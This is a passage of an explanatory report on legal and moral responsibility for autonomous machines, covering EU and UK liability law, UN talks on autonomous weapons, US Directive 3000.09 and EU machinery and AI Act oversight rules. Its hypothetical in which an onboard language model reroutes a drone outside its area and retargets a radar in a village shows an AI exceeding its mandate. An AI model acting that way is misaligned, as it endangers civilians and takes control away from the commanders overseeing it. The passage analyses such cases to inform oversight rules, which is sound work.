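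One reply is that no gap exists. Someone who lets an untrained dog off the lead beside a road cannot predict what it will do, and that is part of why they are to blame. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, such as explaining a decision or making amends, and that people can still use them when a machine is involved. This reply works well for the cabinet because, although nobody foresaw the model's exact choice, the integrator knew that its tilt limit ignored braking.

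The reply is weaker if everyone has been careful. Suppose the limit had allowed for braking, and the cabinet fell because of a combination of events that long testing had never produced. The integrator could still explain what happened and pay for the damage, but blaming anyone would seem unfair. Those who argue that the gap exists think something is missing in such a case. Their critics would call it an accident, like a branch that looked sound falling on a car. Which view is right may depend on whether it was reasonable to use the robot at all.

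Another reply is that a person can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A person of high enough rank would agree, as one of the duties of office, to answer for whatever the weapon does, including things nobody could predict. The storage company's director could do the same for the robot, and would then have a good reason to reject a machine that seemed unreliable.

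But the tracing condition also requires the director to understand the robot, and signing a form does not provide that understanding. If the company makes the supervisor sign to keep the job, the form only settles in advance who will take the blame. Asking someone to accept responsibility in advance is fair only if they can refuse and have the power to change or withdraw the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

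In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that a human operator with little control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and they received much of the early blame.

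A hurried reader of the storage company's log could make the same mistake. The supervisor closed the only other level route, approved the plan and pressed the stop that toppled the cabinet. The integrator does not appear in the log, because its engineers chose the 10-degree limit long before the log began. Any log that starts with the day's request will make the people on shift look more important than the people who designed the machine. The log should therefore record who set each limit and why.

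An operator can be in a moral crumple zone and still have been careless, like the safety driver in the Tempe crash.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly covers software. Its introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A robot sold before that date generally stays under the old rules.

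An injured person generally cannot use a directive against a company until their country has turned it into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. Germany passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria is late; its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

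In Germany, the cabinet's owner would have to prove the robot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court would consider the manual's advice about tall loads, the robot's foreseeable uses, and its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. If the robot was defective, the integrator is liable. The developer is also liable if its model was a faulty component that made the robot defective, and the owner can then claim the full amount from either.

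The integrator cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault arrived in an update after the sale, because it had agreed to automatic updates and kept control of them. The supervisor's use of the stop button does not reduce what the integrator owes the owner either, because the Directive does not let a third party's act lower the manufacturer's liability. This rule makes a moral crumple zone less useful to manufacturers, though national law may let the integrator recover some of the money from the storage company.

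The Directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. Once the owner has made a plausible case, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form. If the integrator doesn't, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the owner to prove. The integrator can rebut either presumption, but this would be hard without a log. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, so it makes sense to keep the records at least that long. EU machinery law also requires logging for some machines.

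The owner's claim against the storage company would rest on contract or negligence, because the company is not the robot's manufacturer. But the company could become liable as a manufacturer if it installed a different planning model itself and the change created a hazard that the integrator's risk assessment had not foreseen.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the existing AI Act was enough.

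### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with blame more directly. Each self-driving car will have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that this company, not the person in the driver's seat, is primarily responsible for driving offences while the self-driving feature is on. The person must still take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. The Act creates licensed operators for cars that need nobody at the wheel. It also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold or falsify important safety information.

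Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that restrictions on how companies can market automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027.

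The Act will keep some people out of the moral crumple zone, but only in cars that the authorities have approved as self-driving. It would probably not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, who was testing an unfinished system.

Compensation for crashes comes under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while companies argue about the software.

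### Does strict liability settle the matter?

If the integrator is strictly liable and its insurer pays promptly, the cabinet's owner never has to find out which engineer chose the tilt limit. Strict liability also gives the integrator a financial reason to correct the limit.

But the Directive does not compensate everyone. It does not cover damage to the label printer, because the printer belongs to a business that uses it only for work. It also would not cover the children near the vineyard if they breathed in spray but suffered no injury. National laws will also differ. The Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it. The defence might apply to an unforeseeable failure of a planning model, but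 it is unlikely to help an integrator that overlooked braking on a slope.

Who pays is also a poor guide to who is to blame, because a careful manufacturer may have to pay when a careless developer does not. The Directive even allows a small software firm's contract to bar the integrator from recovering the money from the firm. A quick settlement can leave blame less clear, because no court examines the log.

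This may not matter much for a cabinet, but after a death the family may want to know who could have prevented it, and a criminal court normally has to establish what a particular person did wrong. Near misses lead to no payment, even when they expose the same fault. If the cabinet had only wobbled, nobody would have had a claim, but the integrator would have had just as much reason to read the log and correct the limit on every robot it had sold.

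## Rules for weapons

The storage company's log helped explain why a robot took a cabinet down a ramp. But if an armed drone gives up its assigned target and attacks another, people may already be dead when an investigator opens the log. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that calls for control and human judgement. An earlier draft included a rule that states should stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, but accounts conflict on whether that rule is in the final text.

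### How the UN talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text or force the removal of a sentence. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

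The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### The draft of December 2025

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets, so the draft would cover a drone that searches an area for radars even if a commander chose the area and the type of target.

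The draft lists measures that states "should" take to keep such weapons under human judgement and control:

- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself.
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
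- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.
- Operate it under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.

These limits resemble the bridge inspector's mandate, but they cap engagements instead of revisions. The clause on mission parameters protects the other limits, because without it the model could change a limit of one hour to three.

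The draft uses "should", which expresses advice rather than a duty, and gives no figures for its limits. Because it says "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer could satisfy the measure on deactivation even if nobody could recall it. "Human intervention" could mean a considered decision or just a tap on a notice like the one the vineyard operator received.

Under another provision, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. For a weapon that runs on AI models, this would probably include a new version of the model that plans its attacks.

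### The mission-parameters clause in 2026

On 28 January, Robert in den Bosch consulted the CCW's observers, which include campaign groups and states outside the convention. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records an objection to the word "significantly". The word causes trouble because several extensions of a search area, like the bridge drone's shifts downstream, could each look minor but together take in a town. The drone itself would also have to judge which changes are significant, because no person has to look at the others.

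The June version was stricter, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean newsweekly 한겨레21. That version barred a weapon in operation from substantially changing its targets or mission parameters unless a human made or approved the change. Approval is more demanding than "intervention" and amounts to re-authorisation. In a statement to the group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep the assurance that "only a human can change" these parameters. That summary is stricter than the clause, which let the weapon make smaller changes without human approval.

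The UN's transcripts of that session are unofficial and were produced by speech recognition, so their wording and paragraph numbers may contain errors. In the transcript of 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the chair explains that the revised draft uses "material" because terms such as "substantially" are unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers usually call a change material if it could affect somebody's decision, so the word suits the purpose better than one about size. But the drone must still identify which changes would have mattered to its commander.

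On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record how it understood paragraph 36(d). According to a United Nations transcript, it took the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. This is the natural meaning of the clause for navigation, but self-protection is less simple. A drone that swerves to avoid a missile is still on its mission. If it fires at the launcher, however, it attacks something that its commander may never have considered.

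The sources conflict on what happened to the mission-parameters clause. 한겨레21 compared the June draft with the final report and found that the clause and the cap on engagements had been removed. Yet Turkey was still interpreting such a clause on the last day. Delegates may have deleted it that evening, or the article may have missed a reworded version. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists deletions from the report but does not mention this clause, although the organisation had asked delegates to keep it. The chair's remarks and Human Rights Watch's list do confirm several of the other deletions that the Korean article reports. Anyone relying on the clause would need to check paragraph 36 of CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 first.

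### What the final report lost

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Its scope also shrank from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the branch that governs conduct in war.

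The last of these deletions matters most for a weapon that revises its plan. 한겨레21 reports that Russia, India and Israel called terms such as "traceability" unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An investigator would need these records to learn why a drone changed its target. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for weapons to be predictable.

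The article also reports that the text no longer bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but that lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria found the late objections hard to understand because the ban had long been in the text without complaint.

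The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Switzerland warned on 3 September that further cuts could endanger the whole package, but negotiators made more cuts before the talks ended.

Delegates also argued about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Opponents worried that under the new wording a machine might supply the control. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another UN transcript. Pakistan had explained in 2025 why both words matter. Judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.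 Control is the ability to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing an attack. An operator has judgement without control if they can see that a drone has chosen the wrong target but cannot recall it.

The final text may be broader than the earlier drafts in one respect. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include parts of a network that are not weapons, such as a sensor or an analysis program that feeds data to one. A language model on a distant server could likewise count as part of a weapon if it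 helps to choose the target. Sari is unsure whether the negotiators intended such a broad definition.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had also called on the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

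The parties decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough to adopt a decision. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

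The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate was diluted and delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The group must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. Even if the group finishes on time and states choose a protocol, governments would still have to adopt and ratify it, so binding rules are unlikely before 2029.

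During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a higher count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 76.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in bdnews24 (2026). At the Review Conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it called for the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

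Their argument has some force. Commanders must already attack only military targets, take precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties still apply when a language model wrote the route.

Treaty supporters reply that states did not write these laws for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Israel argued that the legality of an attack depends on the information available beforehand, but a drone that changes its own mission may attack a different place from the one its commander assessed. A critic of the treaty could answer that the commander should have considered this before launching the drone. That is a fair way to assign blame afterwards, but a clause on mission parameters would specify when the drone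 must stop and request human approval, which the general duties don't.

The ICRC wants to go further than the expert group. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars. A civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance while it carries ammunition, and that use may not be visible to a camera. For a machine that can choose its own targets, this restriction would remove many of the judgements it is most likely to get wrong. During the Review Conference, the ICRC repeated its call for states to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

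The sides also disagree about timing. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that if states wait, technology will overtake them. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. This would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and if they stayed out of a weapons treaty too, it would not bind two of the countries whose drones matter most.

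### US Directive 3000.09

The United States already has rules for its own forces in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive is a Department of Defense policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other states. Sari (2026), a legal paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the version of 25 January 2023, which suggests that version was still current when the paper was written, though it may have been revised since.

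The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for each attack. A commander might exercise this judgement in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. What counts as enough judgement can vary with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. For example, a ship's defence against incoming missiles has seconds to fire, while a drone looking for parked vehicles may have an hour. The US delegation used similar reasoning at the UN in March 2026, when it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026) covers the same session for a disarmament campaign in *CCW Report,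 Vol. 14, No. 2*.

The flexibility makes sense, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. Two officers could disagree about whether a given level of judgement is appropriate, and the phrase alone offers no way to show that either is wrong.

A more concrete requirement is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. These options correspond to fallback and re-authorisation in the bridge drone example. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't get further input, so it must end the engagement.

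A bill in the US Congress, S.4697, would define an autonomous weapon more broadly, as one that can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", the definition could include a weapon that finds targets by itself but needs a person to fire it.

### A drone that changes its route, then its target

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an armed drone to attack an enemy radar on a bare hill. The order names that radar and permits one attack, between 5:00 and 6:00, within a rectangle 20 kilometres long and 10 wide. A language model on board writes the route and can revise it.

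At 5:12 the model steers the drone round a storm. At 5:20 it saves fuel by taking a shortcut that goes 400 metres outside the rectangle. At 5:31 the drone reaches the hill and finds it empty. Its camera detects another radar of the same type six kilometres away, inside the rectangle but parked in a village street, and the model plans an attack on it.

| Revision | UN draft of December 2025 | Directive 3000.09 |
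|---|---|---|
| Round the storm, inside the rectangle | Allowed, since no mission parameter changes | Allowed, since the constraints still hold |
| 400 metres outside the rectangle | Needs a human if the change is "significant" | Depends on whether the commander meant to limit the whole flight or only the attack |
| The radar in the village | Needs a human if the named radar is a mission parameter; a human must also assess the legal obligations | The drone must end the engagement or ask, because the commander intended a different target |

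The directive is clearer on the second radar. The December draft does not define mission parameters, and its four listed limits include the type of target but not the individual target. A defender of the drone could argue that the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks are all unchanged. That argument would have been harder to make under the June wording, which expressly mentioned targets.

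Suppose the commander had instead written "any radar of this type in the rectangle". The radar in the village would fit the order, so the drone would not have changed its parameters. Turkey's reading would therefore allow it to carry on. The directive would probably allow it too, if the order matched what the commander intended. But the commander had pictured a bare hill, so nobody would have weighed the harm to the people in the village, much as nobody had weighed spraying beside the school during break. The draft separately calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, which might prevent this if one assessment before launch is not enough. Under Article 36's original idea of control over each attack, a person would have to consider the new location.

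The commander can close the gap in the order, for example by prohibiting attacks within 500 metres of a building or requiring approval for any target other than the first. At 50 metres a second, the drone would reach the village in two minutes, which leaves a person little time to study the picture. The drone should therefore circle at a distance while it waits for approval, and return if nobody answers.

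Machine learning can change what a drone targets even if no one changes the order. If the drone's image software updates itself in flight and starts to classify television vans as radars, the drone will target vans even though the order still specifies radars. The December draft addressed this by including real-time machine learning in its clause on mission parameters. A unit that uses such a drone can avoid the problem by switching off learning during missions and testing any new version before the next flight.

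### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 drew wide attention to AI-assisted targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone examined each target, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets beforehand.

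One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The strike and the campaign's use of Maven seem well established, but the cause of the error is not. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

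Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a person did approve each target, the UN text's definition of an autonomous weapon would probably not cover the system. That person could still have approved a target using old information, with too little time to check it.

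## Rules and standards for civilian machines

The European Union's machinery safety law excludes weapons and anything specially designed for military or police use, so it would not apply to the drone that found a radar in a village street. It covers the warehouse robot, the site vehicle and the storage company's robot. From 20 January 2027, it will include rules for machines whose behaviour can change after sale.

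Those rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it binds companies directly in every EU country. Cars, tractors and ships mostly have separate laws. Drones are exempt only where aviation law already covers the relevant safety requirements, so the vineyard drone might also have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on spraying. Those rules require that an operator can stop the spray immediately and that the design prevents drift.

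Suppose a hospital buys a new delivery robot in March 2027. It carries medicines, linen and blood samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. A language model plans each round and can revise the plan on the way. A camera system trained by machine learning detects people and stops the robot before it reaches them. One supervisor in the basement looks after eight of these robots. The robot doesn't treat patients, so it is probably ordinary machinery and not a medical device.

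### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The regulation sets three requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on how its safety software makes decisions, and those data must last for one year.
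- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first requirement resembles a mandate, but the manufacturer normally defines the task and the space before sale, for every job the robot will ever do. If the manual defines the task as "transporting items within the hospital" and the space as every corridor, the robot would be allowed to cut through the outpatients' waiting room and leave a box of morphine with a visitor. An assessor should therefore identify the worst thing the robot could do within the definition.

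The second requirement covers safety systems but not planning, so the robot must be able to record why it stopped for a wheelchair but need not record why the model chose the waiting room. The records serve only to prove compliance when an authority asks. If a patient is hurt in June 2027 and sues in 2029, the records may no longer exist, even though the liability rules generally allow ten years for a claim. A separate requirement provides for a five-year log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale.

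It is also unclear which machines must meet these three requirements. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation contains no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after they are sold. The hospital's language model would not count because it stays the same between updates, even though its plans change every few minutes. A wider reading would include any behaviour that comes from machine learning.

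Whichever reading is right, every machine is subject to the rule that neither it nor its operators may change its settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. This is a better test than the word "significantly" in the UN's draft clause on mission parameters, because it depends on the consequences of a change. In the hospital, however, the robot's own software would usually have to predict those consequences.

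Designers must also avoid assigning people monitoring work that "requires lengthy concentration", the kind of work Bainbridge warned about. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must give operators an explanation they can understand of what it is going to do and why. A language model can easily generate such an explanation, but the reason given may not be the real one.

### What a supervisor may do from a distance

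The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement while its essential safety functions keep working. Where relevant, such a machine needs a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a person receives information and alerts and can give a few commands.

The supervisor may order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state, but only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. The link must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of dangers that require a person to intervene. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

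The regulation suits supervision of several robots by one person, since it describes the surveillance as "non permanent", but it doesn't limit how many. It also requires an active link, which can exist without a supervisor at the desk. An assessor would have to work out whether one person can answer alerts from eight robots in time, as with the drones that queued for attention.

The short list of orders complicates re-authorisation. If the lift fails and the model proposes a route through the waiting room, the supervisor may want to reply, "No, use the service corridor." Read literally, the list does not allow the supervisory function to carry that order. The manufacturer could have the robot wait at a safe spot and treat "start" as approval of the route on the screen. To change the route, the supervisor could send a new job through the hospital's ordering system. The list protects people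 from a distant supervisor who steers a robot badly, but its drafters seem to have expected that no human would need to decide the route.

### Which parts an outsider assesses

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare that they comply. The European Parliament lists six categories that must be assessed by a third party, known as a notified body. Four cover familiar equipment, such as vehicle lifts and drive-shaft guards. The other two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, with one category for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

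For the second of these, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). At the hospital, the camera system that detects a wheelchair and stops the robot would probably need outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. The planning model decides where the morphine goes, but it would not need outside assessment because its job is to deliver things. It would therefore get less independent scrutiny than the camera system.

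This is reasonable, because a notified body can test a detector against thousands of images of people, while there is no agreed test for whether a delivery round is sensible. But a notified body's number beside the robot's CE mark gives the hospital no evidence about the planner. The certificate for an approved type can also last five years, during which a manufacturer that updates its software monthly would release sixty versions.

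### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's general rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which their developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
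- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

This comes close to the academic accounts of meaningful human control, because it requires understanding as well as a stop button. But it does not require anyone to approve a plan or a revision beforehand, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. The power to reverse an output is also less useful for a robot than for software that ranks job applications, since nobody can reverse a collision.

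Until this year, Article 14 was due to apply directly to some AI in machinery. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved machinery to a list of products that follow their own safety laws. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, describes the change as long contentious and made at short notice.

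| Physical system | How Article 14 reaches it | From |
|---|---|---|
| A security robot that identifies people by their faces from a distance | Directly, because the use is on the Act's high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a lift or a surgical robot | Directly, through the Act's list of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a delivery or warehouse robot | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
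| Cars, aircraft and tractors | Through their own safety laws | No single date |

The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without these additions for more than 18 months. A product normally has to meet only the rules in force when it is sold, so the hospital's robot may never have to meet the additions unless someone later changes it substantially.

Even after that date, the planner may not count as high-risk. An AI system in a machine generally does so only if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment. The July amendment narrowed the definition of a safety function to exclude software meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety. This could include a planner that takes insulin to the wrong ward, but not one that sends towels to the wrong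 hotel room. The manufacturer could answer that a nurse checks every label, and the argument would then depend on how reliably nurses do this.

The Commission's new requirements must reflect the Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. But the instructions it was given do not mention the article that requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For machinery, that duty will have to come from workplace safety law or the hospital's own policy.

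### When a change needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" turns whoever makes it into the manufacturer in the eyes of the law. If the hospital made one, it would have to assess the affected robot again and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. Private individuals who alter a machine for their own use are exempt. A change is substantial under the Machinery Regulation only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

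1. Did it happen after the machine went on the market or into service?
2. Was it something the manufacturer had neither foreseen nor planned?
3. Does it affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk?
4. Does it therefore call for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong?

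| Change to the hospital robot | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The model reroutes the robot through the waiting room | No, because the manufacturer built it to reroute |
| The manufacturer's scheduled update makes the model favour ramps | Almost certainly not, because the manufacturer planned the update |
| The hospital replaces the planner with another company's model | Only if the new model adds a danger that calls for measures of the kind in question 4 |
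| The hospital bolts a taller cabinet onto the robot | Probably, if the robot now needs ballast to stay upright |

A field revision will therefore almost never meet the definition. That is sensible for a detour, because a hospital could not operate if every blocked corridor required a new safety declaration. Scheduled updates are more troubling, because a planned update falls outside the definition however much risk it adds, even one like the storage company's, which made its robot prefer the ramp where the cabinet fell. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover the foreseeable ways a self-evolving machine may develop, so the manufacturer is not free to install dangerous software, but no outsider has to review the update before it is installed.

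The fourth question shows that the drafters had hardware in mind. If a new model starts leaving medicines on unattended desks, the remedy is a better rule about where to leave them, not a guard rail or a heavier base.

The AI Act's separate definition of "substantial modification" fits software better. It covers unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Under that approach, a manufacturer could specify which routes and actions future versions may add, and anything further would need a new assessment. Since the July amendment, however, this definition does not apply directly to AI in machinery.

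Unlike the aviation rules, neither definition expressly covers the combined effect of small changes. Twelve monthly updates could each pass and together produce a robot that behaves quite differently. An assessor can guard against this by running the same test deliveries on the current version and the version the manufacturer originally assessed.

Official guidance may settle some of these doubts. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, the construction equipment industry association's report on an April 2026 meeting, lists substantial modification among the topics still being drafted.

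### Standards and their legal weight

A manufacturer must obey the regulation but may choose whether to follow a technical standard. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard must produce its own evidence that the machine meets those requirements.

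ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on its integration into a complete workplace. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety means that protective features, such as a sensor that stops an arm, must work reliably. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the first part includes a rule that a robot should have a selector, such as a key switch, that locks in each position and allows exactly one operating mode there.

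*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218 in September, but under the old directive, and the whole list lapses on 20 January 2027. In April the European Commission told the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which brings together national authorities and industry, that publishing a first decision under the new regulation was a priority. CECE reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of existing standards. ISO 10218 will give a legal presumption of conformity under the new regulation only if the new list includes it, so a manufacturer should check that list before relying on the standard.

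None of this would help the hospital much. The second part excludes service robots that the public can come near, and the hazards that arise when a robot moves on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). The first part also excludes publicly accessible service robots, as well as healthcare robots. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482, for robots that serve people, are closer to the hospital's case, though an assessor would have to check their scope just as carefully.

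Several other documents deal more directly with control over autonomous systems:

| Document | What it asks for | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
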